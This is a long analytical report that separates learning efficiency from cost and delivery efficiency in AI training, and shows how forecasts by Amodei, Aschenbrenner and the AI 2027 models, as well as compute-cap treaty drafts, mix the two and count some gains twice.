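Gundlach compares hardware by peak speed per dollar of hourly rent. A TPU v3 device delivered 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour, or 52.5 TFLOP/s per dollar. For the H100, Gundlach uses 1,979 TFLOP/s at $3.44 an hour, or 575 TFLOP/s per dollar. That is an 11-fold improvement, which Gundlach rounds to 10.

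The number of operations fell about 3-fold. Karpathy trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens, while GPT-2 XL probably trained on about 100 billion, counting repeated passes through the same text. Using better text and avoiding most of the repetition both helped.

The remainder is the gain in delivery efficiency:

$50,000/(10 × 3 × $672) ≈ 2.5

Gundlach gives 2.25, which is what the unrounded hardware factor of 11 produces. Starting from $43,000 instead lowers the remainder to about 2.

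This result depends considerably on the number format. An H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, but the TPU's 420 TFLOP/s is a 16-bit rate. If we use the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, hardware improved only 5.5-fold and the remainder rises to between 3.9 and 4.5.

Estimating utilization directly gives a similar answer. Training GPT-2 XL took about 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion, or 9 × 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's 32 devices could have performed 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in the week of training, so utilization was about 11%. Karpathy's run took up to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Its $672 bought about 195 chip-hours, enough for 7 × 10^20 FLOP at peak, so utilization was up to 39%, about 3.5 times GPT-2's.

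These estimates all depend on a guess about how many times GPT-2 XL went through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, while published claims include 12, 20 and 100. With 20 passes, the original run would have used twice as many operations, so the reduction in operations would double and the gain in delivery would halve. Gundlach warns that prices and pass counts could be off by a factor of four, so the delivery gain could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

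### GPT-2 for $73

By January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat had brought the cost of beating GPT-2 down to $73. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits newer chips, better software such as FlashAttention-3 and torch.compile, better algorithms such as Muon, and better data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that the reduction comes roughly from multiplying 6× for hardware, 5× for learning algorithms, 2.5× for optimizations and 8× for data.

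The prices allow a check on the first factor. At $3 an hour, an H100 provides 330 TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly price with 16-bit numbers, 6.3 times as much as the TPU. Dividing the measured fall, about 590-fold, by 6.3 leaves a fall of roughly 94-fold due to everything else.

Learning contributes far more to the factor of 94 than delivery does, but the exact split is harder to determine. Byrnes assigns a factor of 2.5 to delivery and 40 to learning, including data. If nanochat reached the same utilization as Karpathy's 2024 run, delivery would contribute about 3.5 and learning about 27.

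In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the overall fall in cost at about 2.5-fold a year. Spread evenly over seven years, Byrnes's factors come to about 1.3-fold a year from hardware, 1.7-fold from learning and 1.14-fold from delivery.

### An early-2024 estimate for GPT-3

According to an informal estimate from early 2024, OpenAI would by then have needed 170 times fewer operations and 414 times less hardware to train a model as capable as GPT-3. The hardware figure counts chip-hours adjusted for each chip's peak 16-bit speed, so it doesn't include the benefit of faster chips. By that measure, 1,264 H100s equal the 10,000 V100s that OpenAI used, and they would have finished training in under an hour instead of 14.8 days.

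The figure of 170 came from five guesses: a factor of 2.5 for improved transformer components, 2.5 for sparse models, 3 for a better balance between parameters and tokens, 2.2 for better data and 3.5 for techniques that OpenAI had not published. These multiply to 144, but each had a wide range, and sampling from the ranges gave a median of 170. A sixth factor, also 2.5, covered getting more operations per second from the same hardware. GPT-3 had run at just under 20% utilization, other developers had since reported 40–46%, and 8-bit training was expected to bring a further gain.

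Nobody trained the model, and the estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Some of its factors look high in light of later work. Gundlach and colleagues found that four newer components together improved their small transformer by a factor of only 1.33, and they put the gain from sparse models at a factor of 2 at most. The factor for unpublished techniques could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 13. The delivery factor had better evidence because it started from measured utilization.

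The last column of this table shows how much of the software gain came from delivery, on a logarithmic scale. Software here means everything except hardware and rent, so it includes better training data.

| Comparison | Total reduction | Hardware and rent | Fewer operations | Better delivery | Delivery's share of the software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, 2024–2026 (Gundlach) | 31-fold in time | Fixed | 28 | 1.1 | 3% |
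| GPT-2 to the speedrun, 2019–2026 (Whitfill) | 707-fold in time | Fixed | 27 to 41 | 17 to 26 | 43–50% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2019–2024 (Gundlach) | 74-fold in dollars | 11 | 3 | 2.25 | 42% |
| The same, with 16-bit peaks for both chips | 74-fold in dollars | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 58% |
| GPT-2 to nanochat, 2019–2026 (Byrnes) | 600-fold in dollars | 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 20% |
| GPT-3, 2020 to early 2024 | 414-fold in adjusted chip-hours | Excluded | 170 | 2.4 | 15% |

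Apart from Whitfill's, the estimates for delivery all lie between 1.1 and 4.5. Delivery's share varies so much mainly because the estimated savings in operations range from 3-fold to 170-fold. In the 2024 replication of GPT-2 XL, learning had improved only 3-fold, so a modest gain in utilization was about as important. A similar gain mattered much less in nanochat, which also benefited from new algorithms and better data.

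### The ceiling on delivery gains

Byrnes argues that delivery gains can't compound forever because utilization can't pass 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. Learning efficiency has no such obvious limit.

Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would make a training run like GPT-3's 5 times faster. If every halving of the number of bits doubled the chip's peak rate, going from 16 bits to 1 would make it another 16 times faster. Together, these changes could speed up the run by at most 80-fold, and a developer could make that gain only once. Learning efficiency would grow by the same factor in a little over nine years at 1.6-fold a year, or in less than two years at Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year.

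The practical ceiling is much lower, because four-bit training already raises the loss and shorter formats speed up only part of the work.

The argument doesn't depend on rapid progress in learning. Byrnes believes that, setting aside the transformer and data, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. A bounded gain can also exceed an unbounded one for a long time, and may have done so for GPT-2, judging by Whitfill's figures.

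### Fixed setups and moving ones

The apparent size of delivery gains depends on the baseline. For a fixed setup, Byrnes guesses a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version and a 3-fold gain over the version in use many months later. Because utilization cannot exceed 100%, gains this large are possible without a shorter number format only if the first version runs at 5% utilization or less and the later one at 33% or less.

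Setups change over time, and faster chips can lower utilization just as larger clusters do. Suppose a chip spends 40% of its time on arithmetic and 60% waiting for data. A new chip does arithmetic twice as fast but receives data no faster. A job that took 100 seconds now takes 20 seconds of arithmetic and 60 of waiting, so utilization falls to 25%. If engineers cut the waiting to 30 seconds, the job takes 50 seconds and utilization returns to 40%. This makes the new chip 1.6 times as productive, but a yearly record of utilization would show 40% both before and after.

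A commenter on Byrnes's article wrote that GPU utilization tends to fall with each generation, and that modern GPUs reach about 60% of their peak performance even on pure matrix multiplication, compared with about 95% for Google's TPUs.

### Utilization since 2019

The first version of the article allowed for a gain of up to 20-fold from optimizations. Another commenter replied that published figures support something closer to 2-fold. The commenter, who drafted most of the reply with Claude, listed five training systems and models. The table adds GPT-3 and Beam to these.

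| Run or system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | just under 20% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39%, relative to the 16-bit peak |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% in steady running |

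In the commenter's list, the highest utilization figure is 1.8 times the lowest. Including GPT-3 and Beam raises that ratio to about 2.8, but there is no clear upward trend, and the newest run's figure is close to GPT-3's. These figures may not be typical, since developers with low utilization have little reason to publish it.

Byrnes accepted the point about utilization and rewrote the section, but kept the 20-fold guess for a hasty baseline. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Explaining why training bills fell between 2019 and 2026 requires the change in utilization from one real setup to the next, which is small. The value of the engineers' work depends on how much worse the current chips would perform without it, and that difference could be several times larger. Adding the larger figure to an account that already includes faster chips and larger clusters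 risks counting the same gain twice.

### Work that makes larger models possible

Even if delivery adds so little to the trend, developers have a reason to invest heavily in it. According to Gundlach, much of this work mainly makes it possible to train models that would otherwise be impractical, rather than reducing costs.

GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, more than four times the memory of an H100, and training also has to store gradients and intermediate values. Without software that splits a model across many chips, GPT-3 could not be trained on such hardware in any amount of time. The gain from that software can't be expressed as a ratio, because there is no old cost to compare with the new one.

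Work on kernels, communication and scheduling has contributed to the growth of training compute. Between the single V100 in the first row of the table and the 16,000 H100s used to train Llama 3.1, the combined peak rate rose by a factor of more than 100,000, while utilization rose from 30% to about 40%. Keeping utilization from falling over that range took years of this work. The work also improves learning efficiency indirectly, because some of the largest gains in learning efficiency grow with scale, and developers can get them only if they can train at that scale.

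Gundlach also points to problems that small training contests don't cover, such as the size of the KV cache and the difficulty of keeping chips busy during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

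## How forecasts and effective-compute estimates mix the two

Forecasters often multiply a yearly rate of algorithmic progress by the yearly growth in compute. If the rate measures learning efficiency, the product is the growth in effective compute. If it measures cost efficiency, the product counts better chips and higher utilization twice, because they have already raised the number of operations. The two rates are easy to confuse because both are called algorithmic progress and both are often a factor of around 3 or 4 a year.

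### Amodei's compute multiplier

By January 2025, DeepSeek had released models that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported training cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that this was no reason to relax American controls on chip exports, because training costs had been falling quickly for years.

Amodei starts from a curve that relates capability to training cost. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. New ideas shift this curve. With a "compute multiplier" of 2, a developer can train the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10.

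Despite its name, the compute multiplier is a ratio of dollars, and it measures the broad version of cost efficiency. Amodei's examples are a change to the transformer and a more efficient way of running a model on the hardware. He adds, "New generations of hardware also have the same effect." A better learning rule, a faster kernel and a cheaper chip could each have a multiplier of 2.

Amodei cites a 2020 paper from his team that put the yearly shift "due to algorithmic progress" at about 1.68x. This is almost certainly Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet-level accuracy, since a doubling every 16 months is 2^(12/16), or 1.68x, a year. Their figure counts operations and comes from image classifiers. Amodei says that progress has probably sped up since then and that the figure "also doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". He guesses that the number today is about 4x.

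The figure of 4 could be an updated version of the 2020 rate, still measured in operations. It could also be the whole yearly shift of the dollar curve, including better utilization and new chips. The dollar reading fits the rest of the essay better, because Amodei later calls the same figure a trend in cost.

If the 4 is in dollars, a rough split is possible. Byrnes's breakdown of the savings between GPT-2 and nanochat implies gains of about 1.3-fold a year from hardware and 1.14-fold from delivery. At those rates:

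learning efficiency = 4 / (1.3 × 1.14) ≈ 2.7 a year

That is close to the 2.8 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models. Treating the 4 as a rate of learning efficiency would overstate that rate by about half.

### DeepSeek's bill and GPT-4's price

Amodei uses the rate to judge what DeepSeek-V3 should have cost. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so at that rate an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much. Amodei considered DeepSeek-V3 worse by a factor of about 2 on the curve, so a cost as low as one-eighth of Sonnet's would be normal. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million.

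Whether DeepSeek-V3 was ahead of the cost trend depends on the annual rate assumed. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, DeepSeek-V3 was 5 times cheaper, which is well within a trend of 4-fold a year. At 1.68-fold a year, the trend would predict a saving of at most 2 × 1.68, or 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek-V3 would look clearly ahead of it.

A rate in dollars is the right kind for comparing what two training runs cost, but the part that comes from better hardware may not apply over so short a period. DeepSeek trained on H800s, a variant of the H100, so it probably gained little from a new generation of chips. Without the factor of 1.3 for hardware, the expected saving drops from 8-fold to about 6-fold. That would still be enough to account for DeepSeek-V3's lower cost in this example, but by a smaller margin.

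Amodei supports the trend with the prices that companies charge customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about 10 times less. Amodei reasons that a shift in the training curve also shifts the curve for running models. But a tenfold fall in 15 months is 6.3-fold a year, which is faster than the training trend. The two prices also come from different companies, which may have had different profit margins. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

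Later in the essay, Amodei compares this tenfold fall in price directly with DeepSeek's savings on training. By then, a rate first measured in operations for image classifiers has become a trend in training costs, supported by the price of running a chatbot.

### Byrnes's double-counting argument

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that much of the 4-fold annual gain comes from double-counting. Amodei has worked on transformer language models for at least seven years, and a 4-fold gain each year for seven years would compound to 16,384-fold. Byrnes can't find improvements anywhere near that large. Apart from the transformer itself, he attributes less than a 10-fold gain since 2018 to better learning algorithms, and optimizations such as faster kernels eventually reach a limit.

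He gives two examples of how a company might overcount. One is the developer whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. Suppose the developer had 10,000 chips and now has 15,000:

| | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Just after the purchase | 15,000 | 40% | 6,000 |
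| After the engineers' work | 15,000 | 60% | 9,000 |

The engineers have made the larger cluster 1.5 times as productive, which Amodei might count as a compute multiplier of 1.5. But the same gain also raised the company's operations per day 1.5-fold, from 6,000 to 9,000 in these units, so multiplying the two figures counts the gain twice and gives 2.25. Byrnes would put the whole gain under "more compute", because the cluster grew while utilization ended at its original level.

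In the other example, the developer buys a new chip that supports a shorter number format. The developer's staff adapt the training method until the format works without much loss of performance, and the price of training falls 1.3-fold. The developer could reasonably credit its staff, while an outsider would see only a chip with more operations per dollar and would credit the hardware. Someone who accepts both descriptions and multiplies the two gains would calculate a 1.69-fold saving, when the actual saving was 1.3-fold.

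Both examples depend on a further step that Amodei doesn't take in his essay. Calling the engineers' work a multiplier of 1.5 causes a problem only when someone multiplies it by the growth in operations. Byrnes assumes that people who use the rate will do this, and some probably do, but Amodei applies the rate to dollars. The objection is therefore stronger against readers who use the figure of 4 in their own forecasts than against the essay. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, is still unsure what Amodei meant and asks for better explanations.

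Some commenters suggested that the rate might be 4 now but was lower in the past. Amodei's remark in the essay that progress has probably sped up supports this. Byrnes replied that Amodei must still believe in a total gain of at least 3,000 over seven years, which Byrnes considers far too high.

A total gain of 3,000-fold is less strange when measured in dollars. Suppose learning efficiency grew 1.68-fold a year at the start of the seven years, and that rate rose steadily to 2.7-fold by the end. The average would be about 2.13-fold a year, for a total of about 200-fold. Multiplying this by 6.3 for hardware, which improves 1.3-fold a year, and by 2.5 for delivery gives roughly 3,000. The 200-fold gain from learning and data is still five times what Byrnes assigns to them between GPT-2 and nanochat, so the disagreement remains but is much smaller.

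Byrnes also considers two explanations for some of Amodei's multipliers that don't involve counting anything twice. Some could come from better data, including text from human experts or larger models, and others from the methods that make long inputs practical. He doubts that Amodei would credit those methods with more than a 100-fold gain, but doesn't rule it out.

### How the error compounds

Either of these products gives the growth in effective compute:

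growth in effective compute = growth in operations × gain in learning efficiency

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × gain in cost efficiency

The two equations agree because each includes chips, rents and utilization exactly once. When a developer spends the same money on faster chips, operations grow in one equation and cost efficiency rises in the other. Multiplying growth in operations by the gain in cost efficiency is a mistake because it counts the faster chips twice.

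Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the equation with operations. Its examples of innovations, rotary embeddings and data filtering, both reduce the number of operations needed. The informal early-2024 estimate for GPT-3 treats operations and chip time as equally valid measures and calculates a separate gain for each, so it gives both a 170-fold and a 414-fold figure.

An older forecasting tool shows how much such figures differ. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates when developers will have enough compute to train AI that transforms the economy, with separate inputs for algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency. According to the GPT-3 estimate, its default settings in early 2024 amounted to about 2.3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware efficiency. Hardware efficiency here meant better ways of splitting work across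 chips, other number formats and similar optimizations, which this report calls delivery efficiency.

| Years | Algorithms only, 2.3 a year | Algorithms and delivery, 3.1 a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 28 | 93 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 783 | 8,640 | 11 |

The eight-year row is only a calculation and may not be achievable. An 11-fold gain in delivery would raise GPT-3's 20% utilization to about 220%, so shorter number formats would have to supply a factor of at least 2.2 to keep utilization within 100%.

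Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the growth in effective compute over four years. Frontier developers have increased their training operations about 4.2-fold a year, which compounds to 311-fold over that period. The correct estimate is 311 × 28, or about 8,700-fold. If the forecaster uses the figure that includes delivery, the estimate is 311 × 93, or about 29,000-fold. At that faster rate, effective compute grows 8,700-fold in about three and a half years instead of four.

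A six-month error is small compared with the uncertainty in the rates, since Anson Ho's interval for learning efficiency runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. But it always brings the forecast date forward when delivery is improving, so it doesn't cancel out as random errors can. The error also grows as the rate includes more factors. Amodei's rate of 4-fold a year includes cheaper and faster chips as well as delivery, so using it in place of a learning rate of 2.7-fold would overstate effective compute by a factor of 4.8 over four years.

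A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by multiplying growth in spending by the gain in learning efficiency, which leaves out chips and delivery. If spending tripled every year, effective compute would seem to grow 3 × 2.7, or about 8-fold, a year. With chips and delivery included, the correct figure would be 3 × 4, or 12-fold.

### API prices in *Situational Awareness*

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a widely read 2024 forecast from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. The forecast adds up powers of ten from separate sources of progress. Training compute grows by about half a power of ten a year, or 3.2-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows at about the same rate. A third source, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", covers changes that make existing abilities more useful, such as giving models tools.

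Aschenbrenner describes algorithmic efficiency in terms of training compute, where a better algorithm might reach the same performance with 10 times less. But some of the evidence is the price of running models. "We can infer gains from API costs," Aschenbrenner writes, meaning what developers charge other companies for access to a model. About a year after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's price for a model of that level had fallen 6-fold for the text a customer sends and 4-fold for the text the model writes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed almost as well as GPT-4, cost 85 times less for input and 57 times less for output.

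Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of solving half of MATH, a collection of competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. He multiplies a 20-fold fall from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 by a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gives 600. Much of the 20-fold fall comes from making fewer attempts, since Minerva answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. A model that needs only one attempt costs far less to use, even if its training took as many operations or more.

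Aschenbrenner acknowledges that these figures may not match gains in training and that some reflect optimizations for running models. He argues that one improvement often helps with both training and running models, for example by reducing the number of parameters a model needs.

One footnote goes further and derives a training gain from a price. GPT-4 launched at about the same price per token as GPT-3, despite being much more capable. Let C be the growth in training operations between the two models and A the algorithmic gain, so that effective compute grew by C × A. By the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters should grow with the square root of effective compute, and the cost of running a model grows roughly with its parameters. The price stayed the same, so the algorithmic gain must have cancelled the increase:

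A = √(C × A), which gives A = C

Algorithms would then account for half of the growth in effective compute, measured in powers of ten. For example, if training operations grew 100-fold, algorithms would also have improved 100-fold.

This leaves out cheaper operations. Suppose newer chips and better serving software had made each operation h times cheaper by the time GPT-4 came out. Then less of the increase is left for algorithms to cancel:

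A × h = √(C × A), which gives A = C/h²

With h = 3, the algorithmic gain drops from 100-fold to 11-fold, so wrongly crediting a threefold improvement in hardware and delivery to algorithms inflates the result ninefold. Aschenbrenner calls the calculation very naive and offers it only as an illustration, but it shows how far off an estimate of training progress can be when it is based on prices.

The forecast relies less on prices than these examples suggest. Its rate of half an order of magnitude a year comes mainly from studies that count operations for image classifiers and language models. Aschenbrenner is less consistent about number formats. In an addendum, he lists shorter formats under hardware, along with specialized chips. But if a company lowered its prices by running a model in 8 bits, the saving would count as algorithmic under the main text's method.

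### The AI 2027 models

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The forecasting models behind it and its successors mostly separate the two meanings.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers the physical side of the scenario. Dean expects the leading AI company's compute to grow about 3.4-fold a year through 2027. This figure combines three annual rates: chips improve 1.35-fold, factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area, and the leading company's share of the world's compute grows 1.5-fold.

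The 1.35 for chips equals Epoch AI's older setting for hardware efficiency only by coincidence. Dean's rate is the growth in peak performance per unit of chip area, which chipmakers provide, while Epoch AI's was the growth in how much performance software gets out of the chips. A forecaster who saw both numbers labeled "efficiency" could easily assume one was copied from the other.

Dean assumes a constant utilization of 40%, so better kernels don't add to the forecast. Shorter number formats don't either, because Dean scores chips by multiplying peak speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either its 16-bit peak (989 × 16) or its 8-bit peak (1,979 × 8). A company that switched to 8-bit training would perform more operations than Dean's forecast allows for. The forecast omits this delivery gain rather than counting it twice. The omission is small, judging by the 22%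 speed-up in Nvidia's test.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Like several earlier forecasts, it uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, a co-author, moved his personal forecast to a later date, partly because data might become a bottleneck.

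In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project says that software efficiency refers to the training compute required to reach an equal level of capability. This is learning efficiency. But the update also makes effective compute less prominent, and the model's website now defaults to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. One reason for the change is that "equal capability" has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure it. The other is that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

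The model still calculates the index from effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, which stood at 161 in the update and was rising by 15 points a year. The model sets this number so that the current growth in effective compute produces the current rise in the index. If the developers overstated the growth in software efficiency, the model would still match the current rise of 15 points a year, but it would assign too few points to each tenfold increase. It would then predict too small a slowdown in capability if a chip shortage slowed the growth in training compute.

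### Speed-ups in the compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often call the gain in learning efficiency the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of scale, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). By this definition, a faster kernel has a gain of 1 at every scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the compute-equivalent gain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* to ask whether AI would keep improving if governments restricted access to chips. They separate advances that help mainly in large training runs from advances that help at any scale. In their comparisons, they treat compute as proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training steps.

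FlashAttention changes neither number, so they assign it a gain of 1 and report its two- to fourfold speed-up separately. In their own experiments, a model with about 110 million parameters needed as many training steps with FlashAttention as without it to reach the same loss, but training time fell from 484 minutes to 320.

These results also help to explain the 3.5-fold gain that Josephson, a member of the same team, reported for three combined innovations, including FlashAttention. In the paper's smaller model, with about 50 million parameters, layer normalization (which rescales the values inside the network) has a gain of 1.84, and rotary encoding of each token's position has one of 1.87. The product of these gains is 3.43, and the measured gain for all three innovations is 3.48, so FlashAttention seems to have contributed almost nothing. In the 110-million-parameter model, the combined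 gain is only 1.8.

Sanderson and colleagues are less strict with other innovations. Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. They estimate its gain at 4.8 to 7, and both ends of the range come from speed. The 4.8 comes from a model that matched a rival with half the parameters and took 0.55 units of time per step instead of 1.33:

2 × 1.33 / 0.55 ≈ 4.8

The 7 is a rounded average of a 9-fold speed-up in the forward pass and a 6-fold one in the backward pass. When the researchers trained their own models and counted steps, sparse attention had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one, so it slowed learning. Counting steps is somewhat unfair to sparse attention, because each step takes fewer operations. Still, a method can hardly have a gain of 7 and a gain below 1 in the same unit at a similar scale. The researchers attribute the difference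 to scale, arguing that sparse attention is most useful for very long texts in large models.

For sparse models, Sanderson and colleagues give a range of 7 to 11. The 11 comes from dividing the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used for LLaMA 3.1 405B by the 2.788 million used for DeepSeek-V3. The two runs used different types of chip, and the ratio also includes the effects of DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and every other difference between them. Sanderson and colleagues mention the different chips and other algorithmic improvements as confounding factors. Counting operations instead of chip-hours makes little difference in this case, because the operation counts that Zhao and colleagues published give a ratio of 9.8 per token.

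The choice of unit affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that advances which depend on large compute tend to bring larger gains. The paper counts the speedup from sparse attention, which is in that group, but not the speedup from FlashAttention, which is in the other. If both were measured by time, FlashAttention's gain would be 2 to 4, and if both were measured by steps, neither would show much gain in these experiments. The conclusion probably still holds, because the transformer's estimated gain of 20 to 50 is a ratio of operations, but the contrast between the groups becomes weaker.

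Josephson's article also changes the unit of Amodei's figures. To put the team's results in context, it quotes Amodei on how often companies find multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 10, but replaces the abbreviation "CM's", for compute multipliers, with "compute-equivalent multipliers". Amodei had defined the multipliers in dollars and counted new hardware among their causes, but next to a list of compute-equivalent gains they look like savings in operations.

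### Three similar rates

Byrnes compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, with yearly rates of 2.8, about 4 and about 3. The last column of the table gives the growth figure that a forecaster can multiply each rate by without double counting.

| Source | Yearly rate | What falls at a given capability | Growth figure to combine it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 | Operations needed to train a model | Training operations |
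| Amodei | About 4 | Dollars needed to train a model, with chips included | Spending on training |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 | Price of running a model, after dividing by hardware gains | Chip time for running models, adjusted for chip performance |

The estimates may not be fully independent. Josephson notes that Amodei's essay cites work by Epoch AI, whose researchers produced the 2.8.

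The two training rates are closer when both are expressed in dollars. Multiplying the rate of 2.8 in operations by the same yearly gains of 1.3 from hardware and 1.14 from delivery gives 4.1 in dollars, almost exactly Amodei's figure. This agreement is weak support for both rates, since Amodei's figure is a guess and the 90% interval around the 2.8 is 1.5 to 64.

The rate from *The Price of Progress* can't be converted this way, because it describes the price of running finished models. If Byrnes is right that distillation explains most of the decline, the price of running a model at a given capability could keep falling 3-fold a year even if training the large models never became more efficient.

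## What treaty drafts and laws say

Confusing the two meanings of algorithmic progress in a treaty or law can change which research is legal and which models regulators inspect. Most of these texts limit training by the number of operations. Their drafters knew that better methods would let developers do more within a fixed limit, so they restricted research or made the limit adjustable. But they seldom specified which kind of efficiency they meant.

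### A compute cap with a broad definition

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP.

Article I of the draft defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either improves capabilities or reduces the "computational resources, data, time, or cost" needed to develop advanced AI. This definition covers both loss per operation and cost per unit of capability. A better learning rule qualifies because it needs fewer operations. A faster kernel qualifies because it saves time and money, provided that a kernel counts as an AI technique. An 8-bit training recipe qualifies more clearly because it changes the training method.

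A cheaper chip also lowers the cost, but Miotti's definition excludes it because it isn't an advance in AI methods. The definition covers roughly the gains that remain when we compare two runs on the same chip at the same rental price. Amodei's compute multiplier, by contrast, includes new hardware.

The definition has little practical effect, because no other article uses the term. Article III has countries review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, on the grounds that dangerous AI will need "fewer computing resources over time, due to algorithmic progress and other improvements". These other improvements include the discovery of new prompting techniques.

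Because the thresholds count operations, only a gain in learning efficiency is a reason to lower them. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, twice the limit. If a new learning method halves the FLOP needed, the model is no longer above the limit, and the countries should lower the limit. If a new kernel doubles utilization instead, the model still takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and is still illegal. Lowering the limit would then ban only weaker models, which are no more dangerous than before. The phrase "computing resources" could support either decision, since the draft's definition of compute, "processing power and other electronic resources", includes chips.

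The kernel matters for enforcement. Article V has countries report large concentrations of advanced hardware, meaning powerful chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold. A kernel that raises utilization from 20% to 40% cuts the time a single H100 takes to perform 10^21 operations in 16-bit arithmetic from 59 days to 29.

### MIRI's restrictions on research

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a more detailed draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. The proposal also appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

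Unlike Miotti's draft, this one restricts research directly. Article VIII covers improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". "Computational resources" could mean operations or chips, so the wording fits either meaning of algorithmic progress.

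The notes on the article begin with the first meaning, loss per operation. According to them, a ban on some research is necessary to stop capabilities from advancing "even when holding the amount of training FLOP constant". A faster kernel would not advance capabilities under that condition. Elsewhere in the proposal, Scher and colleagues also use evidence measured in operations, citing the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues for a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed for a given capability and a 7.2-fold reduction from the transformer alone.

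But the notes extend the ban to all research that might make AIs "more efficient to train", which could easily include work on a kernel. They add that dangerous training is harder to prevent when it needs only a few chips. That is true whether it needs fewer chips because it takes fewer operations or because utilization is higher.

Other clauses of Article VIII restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. Since hardware has its own clauses, the clause on training methods probably isn't meant to cover it. The article doesn't mention kernels or compilers, which fall between hardware and training methods.

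The article has a separate clause for one kind of delivery efficiency, restricting distributed training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Chips in different buildings exchange data slowly, so an ordinary training run spread across them would have very low utilization. Methods that raise utilization make scattered chips useful for training, even if the number of operations stays the same.

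Article II also suggests a broad reading. Its list of methods for creating frontier models includes "parallelism strategies", ways of splitting work across chips that mostly raise utilization without changing the number of operations required. The list also includes model architectures, data curation and optimizers (rules for adjusting parameters), which affect learning.

Whether Article VIII covers a particular kernel therefore depends first on what "computational resources" means. No kernel qualifies if the term means operations, and if it means chip time, the saving still has to be dramatic. FlashAttention's threefold speed-up of GPT-2 training might meet that test, but the kernel that shortened Beam's training steps by 10% surely wouldn't.

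An 8-bit recipe is more clearly a training method, but it slightly increases the number of operations a model needs, and its 22% speed gain in Nvidia's test is modest. This clause probably wouldn't cover it under either reading. The clause might cover a 4-bit recipe with a much larger speed gain, if the article counts chip time.

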